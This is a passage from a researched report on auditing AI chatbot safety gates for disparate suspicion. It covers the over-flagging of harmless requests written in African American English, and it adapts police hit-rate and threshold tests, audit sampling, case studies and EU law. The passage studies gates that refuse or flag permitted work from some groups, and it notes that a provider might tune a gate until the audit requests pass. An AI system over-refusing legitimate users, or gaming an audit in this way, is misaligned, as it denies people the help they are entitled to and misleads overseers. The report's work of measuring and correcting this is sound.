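Other critics rejected the model itself. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) cites Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer's objection that the model requires officers and drivers to act rationally and drivers to know exactly how likely police are to search them. The model also leaves out evidence created by the offense, such as drugs lying on a seat. In North Carolina, searches succeeded 52% of the time when they were prompted by a sighting of suspected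 contraband, compared with 29% of the time overall.

Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, extended the model to include offenders whom police often don't see. If a driver is unlikely to meet an officer, knowing that the officer would search him may not deter him from offending, and the mechanism that equalises hit rates no longer works. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the approach with more data from Maryland.

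The result also depends on what counts as a success. Knowles and colleagues counted a search as a success if it found any amount of most illegal drugs. In the version published in 2001, they note that if police cared only about large finds, the same data would suggest bias against white drivers.

### How average hit rates mislead

If people don't adjust their behavior as the model's drivers do, some will be far more likely than others to be guilty, and a group's hit rate will depend on how far above the threshold its searched members are. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate it with white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will search only the riskier drivers in each group. The hit rate will be 75% for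 white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, which looks like bias against Black drivers even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

Infra-marginality can also hide bias. Suppose two groups each send 1,000 requests, and the gate has a much lower threshold for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 500 requests | 30% | 30% |
| Risk of the other 500 | 60% | 90% |
| Threshold | 50% | 20% |
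| Requests flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 200 of 550 | 400 of 400 |

The hit rates are identical because B's very risky requests offset its requests with a 30% chance of being malicious, which the gate would have let through from A. The gate flags every harmless user in B. A benchmark test would show that the gate flags B twice as often as A, but the provider could reply that B is riskier, because 60% of its requests are malicious, compared with 45% of A's.

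*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* proposes inferring bias only when both tests agree, meaning that police search a group more often and find contraband on its members less often. If the thresholds were equal, a generally riskier group would have both a higher search rate and a higher hit rate, so more searches with fewer hits would suggest a lower threshold. In the table, the combined test is inconclusive because the hit rates are equal. When applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, the combined test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

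The combined test assumes that one group's share of the people at each level of risk moves in only one direction as risk rises. This assumption can fail if guilt is easier to recognise in one group. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical situations in which police search 71% of "red" drivers with a 39% hit rate, and 64% of "blue" drivers with a 44% hit rate. Both tests suggest bias against red drivers. In the first situation that is correct, because the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. In the second, the threshold is lower for blue drivers, at 25% compared with 30% for red drivers, but officers can more easily tell which blue drivers are guilty.

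Dialect could easily have this effect on a gate. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, NSFW-T separated harmful from harmless prompts less well in AAE than in standard English. A higher flag rate and a lower hit rate in AAE would show that the gate treated AAE speakers worse, but the cause could be a less accurate score, a lower threshold or both.

### How the threshold test works

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test estimates the thresholds themselves. It represents a traffic stop in three steps:

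1. The officer combines everything visible, such as the driver's age and nervousness, into a probability p that the driver has contraband. A curve called a risk distribution describes how p varies among stopped drivers of each race in each police department.
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for drivers of that race.
3. If the officer searches, contraband turns up with probability p.

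It follows that

search rate = share of stopped drivers with p ≥ t

hit rate = average p among those drivers

A researcher can't observe p or t. The records show only how many drivers of each race a department stopped, how many it searched and how many of those searches succeeded. These counts give two rates for each race in each department, the search rate and the success rate. But there are three unknowns, the average and spread of the risk distribution and the threshold. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and only 800 observed rates.

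The model fills this gap by assuming that each risk distribution combines an effect of race that is the same in every department with an effect of department that is the same for every race. That reduces the unknowns to 606. A computer then generates thousands of sets of values for them, favouring those that best account for the recorded searches and hits, and the spread of these sets shows how uncertain each threshold is. The original method could take hours, but Pierson and colleagues used a different family of curves to reduce the time for one analysis of frisks in New York from nearly two hours to under a minute.

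Simoiu and colleagues compared the fitted model with the real data and found a typical error of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 points for hit rates. They also simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop, and the racial gaps persisted. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the model correctly showed little "discrimination". These checks support the model but don't prove that the curves have the right shape, and search and hit rates alone cannot determine the thresholds.

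### Search thresholds in North Carolina and elsewhere

The main analysis covered 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

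On these estimates, police searched Black drivers who had at least a 7% chance of carrying contraband, but white drivers only if the chance was at least 15%. This difference would be hard to infer from the hit rates, which were 29% for Black drivers and 32% for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests bias, but the threshold is close to the one for white drivers.

The order of the thresholds is more reliable than their exact values. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only probable-cause searches and left out any that might have involved people on probation, the thresholds became 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. Higher thresholds make sense because probable cause is a stricter standard, but the size of the change varied greatly between groups.

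The records also did not include the offence that officers suspected. If officers more often suspected Black and Hispanic drivers of serious crimes, and searched for those on less evidence, the thresholds would differ even if officers applied the same standard to drivers of every race suspected of the same crime. An auditor of a gate would face the same problem, because a provider can reasonably flag a possible biological weapon on weaker evidence than a possible phishing email. Estimating thresholds separately for each topic would help.

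In Raleigh, the state's second-largest department by recorded stops, the tests gave conflicting results. Police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. But they found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test put the thresholds at 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under the test's model, the hit rate was higher for Black drivers because a small number of them were very likely to be carrying contraband.

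Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons for trusting the threshold test here. All the tests indicated bias against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh, and earlier research makes bias against white drivers implausible. Both reasons rely on what is likely in general. The third is better because it concerns the searches themselves. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as likely in stops of Black drivers in Raleigh, and such searches usually have high hit rates. This supports the model's explanation but cannot confirm the 6% and 9% figures.

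The Stanford-led team that ran the veil-of-darkness test on nearly 100 million stops also estimated search thresholds for the eight state patrols and six city police departments whose records were good enough.

| Drivers | State patrols: hit rate | State patrols: threshold | City police: hit rate | City police: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.0% | 20.9% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Black | 29.4% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
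| Hispanic | 24.3% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 4.6% |

If the model is right, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. The city police seem to have searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much evidence as they required for white drivers.

Pierson and colleagues adapted the test to New York pedestrian stops, where nobody records the people officers see but do not stop. They assumed officers were equally likely to encounter anyone living in a precinct. For stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, the estimated threshold was around 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people. Halving or doubling the assumed share of white people on the street barely changed these figures. An outsider with a record of a gate's flags, but not of the requests it let through, would need a similar assumption about who was using the system.

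### When the threshold is known

A provider chose the score at which its gate flags a request, so it doesn't have to infer that threshold, but it may not know how much risk the score represents in each group. It could find out by checking only requests that score just above the threshold. Suppose a gate flags scores over 0.50, and reviewers examine requests that score between 0.50 and 0.55. If half of those in standard English are malicious but only a quarter of those in AAE are, the gate is flagging requests in AAE at half the risk it requires for standard English.

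This is close to what Becker's reasoning requires, since it compares borderline cases and leaves out the blatant attacks that distort averages. Researchers studying human decisions can rarely do it because officers and judges don't record a score. An outside auditor of a gate usually wouldn't have scores either, but could try the threshold test, with countries or subjects in place of police departments. The test would then rest on the assumption that two groups differ in risk by a similar amount in every subject, which is doubtful when one group contains most of the virologists.

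### What counts as a hit

Whether a car contains contraband doesn't depend on what the officer suspected before searching it. Even so, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* warns that hit rates are useful only if the recorded outcomes are unbiased. This is a much greater problem for a gate, because blocking a request doesn't show what the user intended.

To test for disparate suspicion, an auditor needs evidence of users' intent. A provider can avoid judging intent by counting a flag as correct whenever the request falls under its rules, but then flags on a penetration tester's authorised work also count as correct.

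The easiest evidence to get is a reviewer's judgement, but the reviewer usually works from the same text as the gate and may misinterpret it in the same way. Suppose the gate flags 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and reviewers recognise every malicious request but also confirm some flags on harmless ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 300 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 700 | 800 |
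| Harmless requests that reviewers call malicious | 35 (5%) | 160 (20%) |
| True hit rate | 30% | 20% |
| Hit rate according to reviewers | 33.5% | 36% |

The gate appears to flag B on weaker evidence when judged by the true figures, but the reviewers' figures make it look slightly more lenient towards B, and more accurate for both groups than it is. A threshold test that used the reviewers' verdicts would also give misleading results. Reviewers who aren't hostile to B might still misread its dialect, as the annotators in Sap and colleagues' study apparently did. Showing reviewers the gate's score could make the problem worse by encouraging them to agree with it.

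A user's later behavior can be better evidence of intent because it may add information that the flagged words lack. If someone asks how to get into a laptop and then how to copy family photos, the innocent explanation becomes more likely. If they ask how to hide the login from the owner, it becomes less likely. Switching the user to a weaker model preserves more of this evidence than suspending the account, since the conversation can continue. But an attacker may leave, so the absence of further suspicious messages doesn't prove innocence. Rewording a blocked request is ambiguous, as is running from the police, because innocent people may do either. Watching one group's accounts more closely would also recreate Harcourt's ratchet.

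Successful appeals can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, particularly if users supply new facts such as a contract or proof of employment. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* describes a precedent in criminal justice, in which Alberto Alesina and Eliana La Ferrara tested for racial bias in death sentences by comparing how often courts later overturned them. Death sentences nearly always receive further review, but a wrongly suspended user may open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

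Unequal appeal rates would distort the comparison. If a provider wrongly suspended 100 users in each of two groups, and 40 appealed successfully in one but 10 in the other, it would record four times as many mistakes against the first group. People who write confidently in the provider's main language, or who have an employer to vouch for them, are probably more likely to appeal. So although a successful appeal is good evidence that a particular flag was wrong, the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often each group is wrongly flagged.

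### Why rare malice weakens both tests

The police searches in these studies mostly had hit rates between 10% and 40%. A gate that screens for rare attacks might have a hit rate of 1%, as in the earlier example where groups A and B had hit rates of 0.98% and 0.49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would have to determine whether each of roughly 4,800 flags per group was correct. If the rates were 32% and 16%, about 110 flags per group would be enough.

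Small reviewing errors also matter much more. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the flags on harmless requests from A and 2% of those from B. The measured hit rates become 1.97% and 2.48%, so B appears to have the higher rate although its true rate is half of A's. More data would not fix this, because the error comes from the reviewers' judgement rather than chance.

Low thresholds also make infra-marginality worse. Suppose a gate flags every request with at least a 0.1% risk of being malicious. In each group, it flags 10,000 borderline requests, of which ten are malicious. It also catches blatant attacks, 100 from group A and 50 from group B. The hit rate is 1.09% for A and 0.60% for B, although the threshold is the same and each group receives 9,990 false flags. The rates differ only because group A has more blatant attacks.

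The threshold test is meant to handle such differences, but it would have to estimate the shape of the risk distribution around 0.1% from a few confirmed attacks, so its assumptions about that shape would largely determine the result. Studies of policing do little to ease this concern, because most of the thresholds they estimated were between 5% and 40%, far above 0.1%.

False positive rates are easier to estimate when malicious requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, nearly all requests in a random sample are harmless, so the flag rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. An auditor can estimate the false positive rate this way without judging anyone's intent, but the groups' harmless requests may differ in subject, which is also a problem for benchmark tests. The auditor can avoid both problems by writing matched harmless requests and sending them to the gate.

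## How to audit an AI system for disparate suspicion

A full audit needs both matched requests, which differ only in dialect, and a sample of real traffic. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's cybersecurity gate flags harmless requests more often in African American English than in standard English. Matched requests can show whether dialect changes the gate's decisions, and the traffic sample is needed to estimate how many real users this affects.

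### Defining the harm and the action

The auditor first has to decide what to count. A total that included both account suspensions and switches to a weaker model would be hard to interpret, because the harms are so different.

An audit's result can depend on how it defines a refusal. Li and colleagues counted GPT-3.5's refusals in two ways. GPT-4o judged whether each reply addressed the request, and a simple program searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Personas aged 13 to 17 received the fewest stock refusals of any age group, because GPT-3.5 tended to change the subject with them instead. An audit that searched only for stock phrases would have made the model look most lenient towards teenagers.

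Published totals can also mix different actions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings to users as suspensions, and that it counts each action separately when it takes several over the same content. The suspension total therefore doesn't show how many people lost access.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the groups to compare, the system action to measure, and the smallest difference that matters. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to report whichever comparison looks worst.

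Each test request should start a new conversation with the memory feature off, since earlier messages can affect the verdict. Thousands of borderline security questions may also make the test account look risky, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to such accounts. If the auditor sends requests in both dialects from the same accounts in random order, this effect should be equal for both dialects.

### Writing matched requests

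Haq and Saldías call native speakers the gold standard for realistic dialect, but they recruited none because people who write freely phrase the same request differently, which can make one version harder for the model. Instead, they drafted their prompts with help from a language model, checked them against linguists' descriptions and changed as little as possible. Their AAE instruction was still garbled, which a native speaker would probably have noticed.

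An auditor can use native speakers and still control the phrasing:

1. A security specialist writes harmless requests of the kind that users really send, such as the question about the brother's laptop.
2. Two AAE speakers separately rewrite each request as they would type it, without changing the task or the reasons given.
3. A third AAE speaker, who hasn't seen the original, explains what each version asks for. If the explanation doesn't match the original, the writers try again.
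4. A standard English speaker also rewords the original, which shows how often rewording alone changes the verdict.

Having two writers helps show whether a result depends on one person's style. The auditor should also send some identical messages twice, because a gate that includes a language model may not always give the same verdict.

Everyday requests alone make a weak test because borderline requests reveal differences more easily. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one of 22 trial personas but not for all of them. Such requests are flagged much more often than ordinary users' requests would be, so an auditor can test both kinds and report the results separately.

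### How many requests an audit needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive rates, the number of harmless requests needed from each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the audit at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if there is one.

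| False positive rates | Harmless requests per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.15% | About 78,000 |
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |

If an audit of 7,700 requests per group found rates of 1% and 1.5%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.35 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 points. A smaller audit that found no significant difference would be poor evidence that the gate treated both groups equally.

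Matching requests can reduce the number an auditor needs. Suppose the gate flags 1% of requests in both versions and another 0.5% only in AAE. About 1,600 pairs would then be enough, because requests that get the same verdict in both versions add no noise to the comparison. If the overall flag rates were the same but the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, the auditor would still need about 7,700 pairs.

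Sending the same request repeatedly is a poor substitute for writing more. If an auditor sends each request m times, and ρ measures how similar the repeated verdicts are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the number of independent results is effectively

total requests / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 requests are sent 77 times each and results for the same request have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 7,700 results provide only about as much information as 197 independent ones. Haq and Saldías reused the same sentence fragments in every condition and accounted for this with a statistical model that allows for some fragments being harder than others. Similarly, thousands of requests from one AAE speaker are mostly evidence about how that person writes.

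### Testing many groups at once

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with biographies of personas who supported each of the 32 teams in the National Football League. It refused fans of some teams, including the Los Angeles Chargers, more often than others. If a model treated all fans equally and an auditor ran 32 independent tests at the 5% level, there would be an 81% chance of at least one "significant" difference. The Chargers result is less likely to be chance than a result from a single test, because it appeared across different types of request, but it rests on only five biographies per team.

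The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. An audit of ten dialects in five subjects makes 50 comparisons, so the threshold for each is 0.1%, and the sample needed to distinguish a rate of 1% from 1.5% grows from 7,700 to about 17,000 per group. Auditors can usually use smaller samples if they choose one or two main comparisons in advance and treat any other surprising result as a reason for a second test.

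### Sampling real traffic

To measure how a gate affects actual users, the auditor needs unflagged requests as well as flagged ones. Suppose AAE speakers send 1,000,000 requests and the gate flags 10,000. Reviewers check 5,000 of the flagged requests and judge 2% malicious, so about 9,800 of the 10,000 flags were false. They also check 5,000 random unflagged requests and find none malicious. The false positive rate is therefore about 0.98%.

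The number of missed malicious requests is much less certain. Finding none in a sample of 5,000 unflagged requests is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.06%, or nearly 600 of the 990,000 unflagged requests. The gate caught about 200 malicious requests, which could be all that were sent or as few as a quarter.

In Sap and colleagues' study, annotators misread AAE less often when they knew the likely dialect, so hiding the dialect from reviewers may not be enough. One solution is to have an AAE speaker restate each message in plain standard English, keeping any ambiguity, and have a second reviewer judge the restatement without knowing the original dialect or whether the gate flagged the message. The sample should mix flagged and unflagged requests so that the second reviewer can't guess which were flagged.

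### Identifying dialects and groups

Providers usually don't know which users speak AAE, so they would have to ask them or infer it from the text. Inference works badly for small groups. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are in AAE, and a dialect detector recognises 90% of those but also mislabels 5% of the rest. Only 27% of the requests it labels as AAE are actually in AAE. If the gate's true false positive rate is 2% for AAE and 1% for everything else, the measured rates will be 1.27% for requests labelled AAE and 1.00% for the rest, so a rate that is twice as high will appear only about a quarter higher.

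The error can also exaggerate a disparity. If the detector recognises AAE only in messages with many dialect features, and the gate reacts most strongly to those same messages, the measured false positive rate would be higher than the rate for AAE as a whole. To correct for either error, the auditor could ask a sample of volunteers how they speak and measure how often the detector is wrong about them.

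Dialect is also an imperfect guide to race. Many Black Americans don't write to chatbots in AAE, so an audit of AAE can't show how a gate treats Black users in general.

### Repeating the audit

Anthropic changed Fable's gates at least three times between July and September 2026, so an audit from June would have been out of date by the autumn. An auditor who runs the same requests after each update can more easily see what changed. But once a provider has seen the requests, it may train on them or adjust the gate until they pass, so the auditor should keep some requests secret and write new ones for each round. If false flags become less common on the old requests but not on the new ones, the gate has probably improved only on requests the provider had seen.

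### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

A provider can study real chats at scale without having its staff read them all. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, written in late 2023 and early January 2024. They removed personal information and used only chats whose settings permitted such analysis. Six models answered the prompts as if the user had a different name, chosen to suggest a gender or race, and GPT-4o compared the answers. OpenAI published only overall figures and general descriptions from the private chats, and quoted examples only from public collections.

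A model's answers vary by chance, so a man may get the more "masculine" of two answers even if the model ignores names. Eloundou and colleagues therefore counted how often the difference matched a harmful stereotype and subtracted how often it reversed the stereotype. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% of random chats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The study found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

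The results for race are less reliable than those for gender because GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white users, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users. Grader models from other companies did not agree with human raters substantially better.

A problem the researchers had early on supports hiding group labels from reviewers. When they told GPT-4o which group had received which answer, it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again when they swapped the labels. Hiding the labels reduced this overreaction.

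The study provides little evidence about suspicion because its main results concern stereotypes and quality. It used only the first message of each chat, and ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. Changing the name also doesn't capture differences in how people write or what they ask about. But a provider could adapt the method by changing the dialect of stored prompts instead of the name and recording the gate's decision on each version. This test wouldn't need a grader to compare answers, though the provider would still have to check that the rewriting preserved the meaning.

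Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions for giving a model a user profile through OpenAI's API, so outsiders can use the same method on public chats, although they cannot repeat the analysis of private ones.

### The Rotterdam welfare audit

Outsiders have occasionally obtained a whole scoring system. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by estimated risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The model had 315 inputs, around 20 of them about language. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model.

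The journalists sent freedom-of-information requests across Europe and negotiated for almost two years. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them both the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts. The data did not contain names or other direct identifiers.

Braun and colleagues first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children, and found that parents were overrepresented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. They then made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic for everyone in each copy and scored them again. Giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the first result came from other characteristics that parents tended to share. An auditor can similarly use real traffic to measure how often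 a gate flags AAE speakers, then use matched requests to measure how much of that is due to their dialect.

Language had a much larger direct effect. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. Rotterdam later acknowledged that its Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background.

The journalists had no record of which people in the data had committed fraud, so they could not compare hit rates or false positive rates, or rule out that the groups differed in conduct. Even the city's records would have been unreliable, because past tips and targeted investigations had influenced who was in them. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The data included only 52 people under 27, while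 a representative sample would have included about 880. The model still relied on age more than on any other factor, and gave young people higher scores.

The code for Rotterdam's model included a program to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The city says other internal checks did find bias, and it suspended the model in 2021 after changing the inputs four times. According to *Reexamining benefit recipients* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city has since looked for a better model and concluded that it can't currently develop one that fits its policy.

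Rotterdam's model is analogous to a chatbot's gate but was easier to audit in one respect, because it received language ability as separate inputs that the journalists could change without altering anything else. A chatbot's gate receives only text, so an auditor has to rewrite the message and then show that its meaning is the same.

### What different auditors can see

| | Outside researcher | Contracted auditor | Provider |
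|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on test requests | Yes, if the product shows them | Yes | Yes |
| Risk scores | Usually not | If the provider agrees | Yes |
| Real requests, including unflagged ones | Only those that users share | If the contract and privacy law allow | Yes, if it keeps them |
| Account restrictions | Only those that users report | If the provider agrees | Yes |
| Users' race or dialect | Only for volunteers | Rarely | Rarely |
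| Decision to publish | The researcher's | Depends on the contract | The provider's |

An outside researcher can run the whole matched-request test through an ordinary account, as long as the provider doesn't suspend the account, but may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier. The provider can see much more, but has a stake in the result and may choose not to publish it. A contracted auditor depends on the provider for access and usually for payment.

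These roles can be combined. An independent team could write the requests and keep them secret until the test, the provider could run them and record the scores, and a contracted auditor could check that the sample of real traffic was random.

### EU rules on sensitive data

To test for racial disparity in real traffic, a provider may need to know or infer users' ethnicity, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data, like health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally allowed providers to use such data to correct bias only in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act and is now in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a new Article 4a extends the permission to other AI systems and models. The permission therefore covers general-purpose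 chatbots.

*Art. 4a AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows the data to be used only when this is "strictly necessary" to detect or correct a bias that is likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. Synthetic or anonymised data must also be inadequate. Since matched requests are synthetic, a provider would presumably have to explain why they weren't enough. One good reason is that matched requests can't show how often real users are affected.

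Providers must also protect the data, delete it after correcting the bias, and keep it from "other parties". The last condition seems to prevent a provider from giving the data to an outside researcher, and could complicate a contracted auditor's work. The digital rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards on such data. For disparate suspicion, the amendment's more obvious limit is that it doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

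### EU rules on access and accuracy

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that OpenAI must also undergo independent audits every year. The announcement does not name any other chatbot.

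It is unsettled how far these duties reach beyond web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT's search function are only part of its EU audience. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* raises a more basic legal doubt, because the DSA applies only to intermediary services and a chatbot is an unusual fit for that category.

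Under Article 40 of the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study risks such as discrimination. If the chat function is covered, they could ask for flag rates by language or a sample of false flags. Other researchers have a right only to data that are publicly accessible on the service, which are useful for studying social media posts but reveal little about refusals in private chats.

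The DSA also requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would be valuable for finding disparities. They must report their moderation staff by language too, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) describes. But the accuracy rule refers to platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the rule may not apply to it.

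Even if it did, the rule would not cover Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which are not official EU languages, and it doesn't distinguish between dialects. A single accuracy figure for each language could also hide large differences in false positives. Researchers could not easily check the figures because, as *Trading nuance for scale* notes, platforms have no duty to report the language of the content they moderate.

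## How to correct a disparity

The right correction depends on the cause. If mislabelled training data made a gate flag messages in African American English (AAE) too often, raising the gate's threshold would let more attacks through without making its scores more accurate.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The score is less accurate for one group | Relabel examples and add more from that group | Fluent annotators and scarce data |
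| The gate reacts to irrelevant style | Rewrite messages in a neutral style before scoring them | New errors, lost evidence |
| The same score means a different risk in each group | Recalibrate the score or change the threshold | Reviewed requests from every group, legal risk |
| The written rules cover too much | Narrow the rules and retrain | More openings for attackers |

### Better labels and broader data

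When annotators misread a dialect, fluent speakers can relabel the examples. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* did this for testing, and the new labels revealed false positives for anger in both GPT models and SpanEmo. The study doesn't show how much retraining on such labels would improve a model. A security gate also needs annotators who can recognise an attack, and few people have both skills. A provider could divide the work between an AAE speaker and a security specialist, as an auditor can.

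Where examples are missing, adding a small number may help a lot. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the 1% of dialect examples that almost closed the gap came to only about 40 prompts. With about 20, showing the classifier those prompts more often during training reduced the average gap in false positive rates from 5.2 percentage points to 3.0. A more complex method that also concentrated on the worst-served group reduced it to 2.9. Kim and colleagues recommend the simpler method, but the gap varied so much between training runs that even the improvement from 5.2 to 3.0 could be chance. Collecting another 20 prompts therefore looks like the better option.

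Retraining can also damage a score in ways a ranking test misses. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, weighted some training examples more heavily. The classifier got better at scoring harmless comments that mentioned an identity group below toxic comments that didn't. However, the gap between groups in calibration (how well a score matches the real chance of harm) grew by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A provider that retrains a gate therefore has to recheck its threshold.

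Another approach adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that this raised six models' scores for matching AAE by 18 to 24 points, compared with 2 to 10 points for instructions in the prompt. The scores measure how models continue a text, so the effect on suspicion is unknown.

Waiting for better models may not close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well guard models ranked implicit hate above harmless messages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score across nine languages rose from 0.65 for a small guard to 0.81 for a larger one from the same family. But the score for Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the score for Hindi written in Latin letters stayed at 0.54.

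### Rewriting messages before scoring them

A provider could rewrite every message in plain standard English before the gate scores it. This would remove dialect as a cue, but rewriting also introduces errors. *ViDia2Std* (2026) found that converting dialect into standard Vietnamese made a program that detects sentiment more accurate overall. However, the program misjudged 80 sentences, about 5% of the total, that it had judged correctly in dialect. In a gate, some errors of this kind would be new false flags.

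Translation into English has not removed differences between languages either. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four commercial models would use a tool to carry out a request. The models did so for 39.1% of requests written in English, 45.6% of those translated from Chinese and 50.0% of those translated from Igbo. Harmful outcomes rose too, from 17.7% for English to 29.5% for Igbo. The translations may have lost some of the wording that made the English requests look dangerous.

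The models in that test saw only the translation. A gate could score both the original and the translation, but the provider would have to decide what to do when the scores disagree. If a high score on either were enough for a flag, the bias in the original's score would remain. If a flag required high scores on both, an attacker could avoid it by getting a low score on just one.

### Recalibrating the score

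A calibrated score of 20% means that 20% of requests with that score are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. Dividing each model's raw score by a single constant cut its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no flags. The models flagged requests they rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, and the correction never moves a rating across that threshold. A provider could therefore truthfully report better calibration without treating any user differently.

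Applying the same constant to everybody also can't close a gap between groups, because each group needs its own correction. In the earlier example, where the classifier doubled every score for one dialect, halving those scores would bring false flags back from 20,000 to 5,000. The provider would need reviewed requests in the dialect to discover the doubling. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) warns that such data may be unavailable for real users' inputs.

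Recalibration does little when a score barely separates harmful messages from harmless ones. A toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless messages a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of harmless messages in French and 58% in Portuguese. It was weak at ranking hateful messages above harmless ones in both languages (0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese). Lowering the Portuguese scores would therefore reduce false flags, but the classifier would also miss more hate.

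### Why not every rate can be equal

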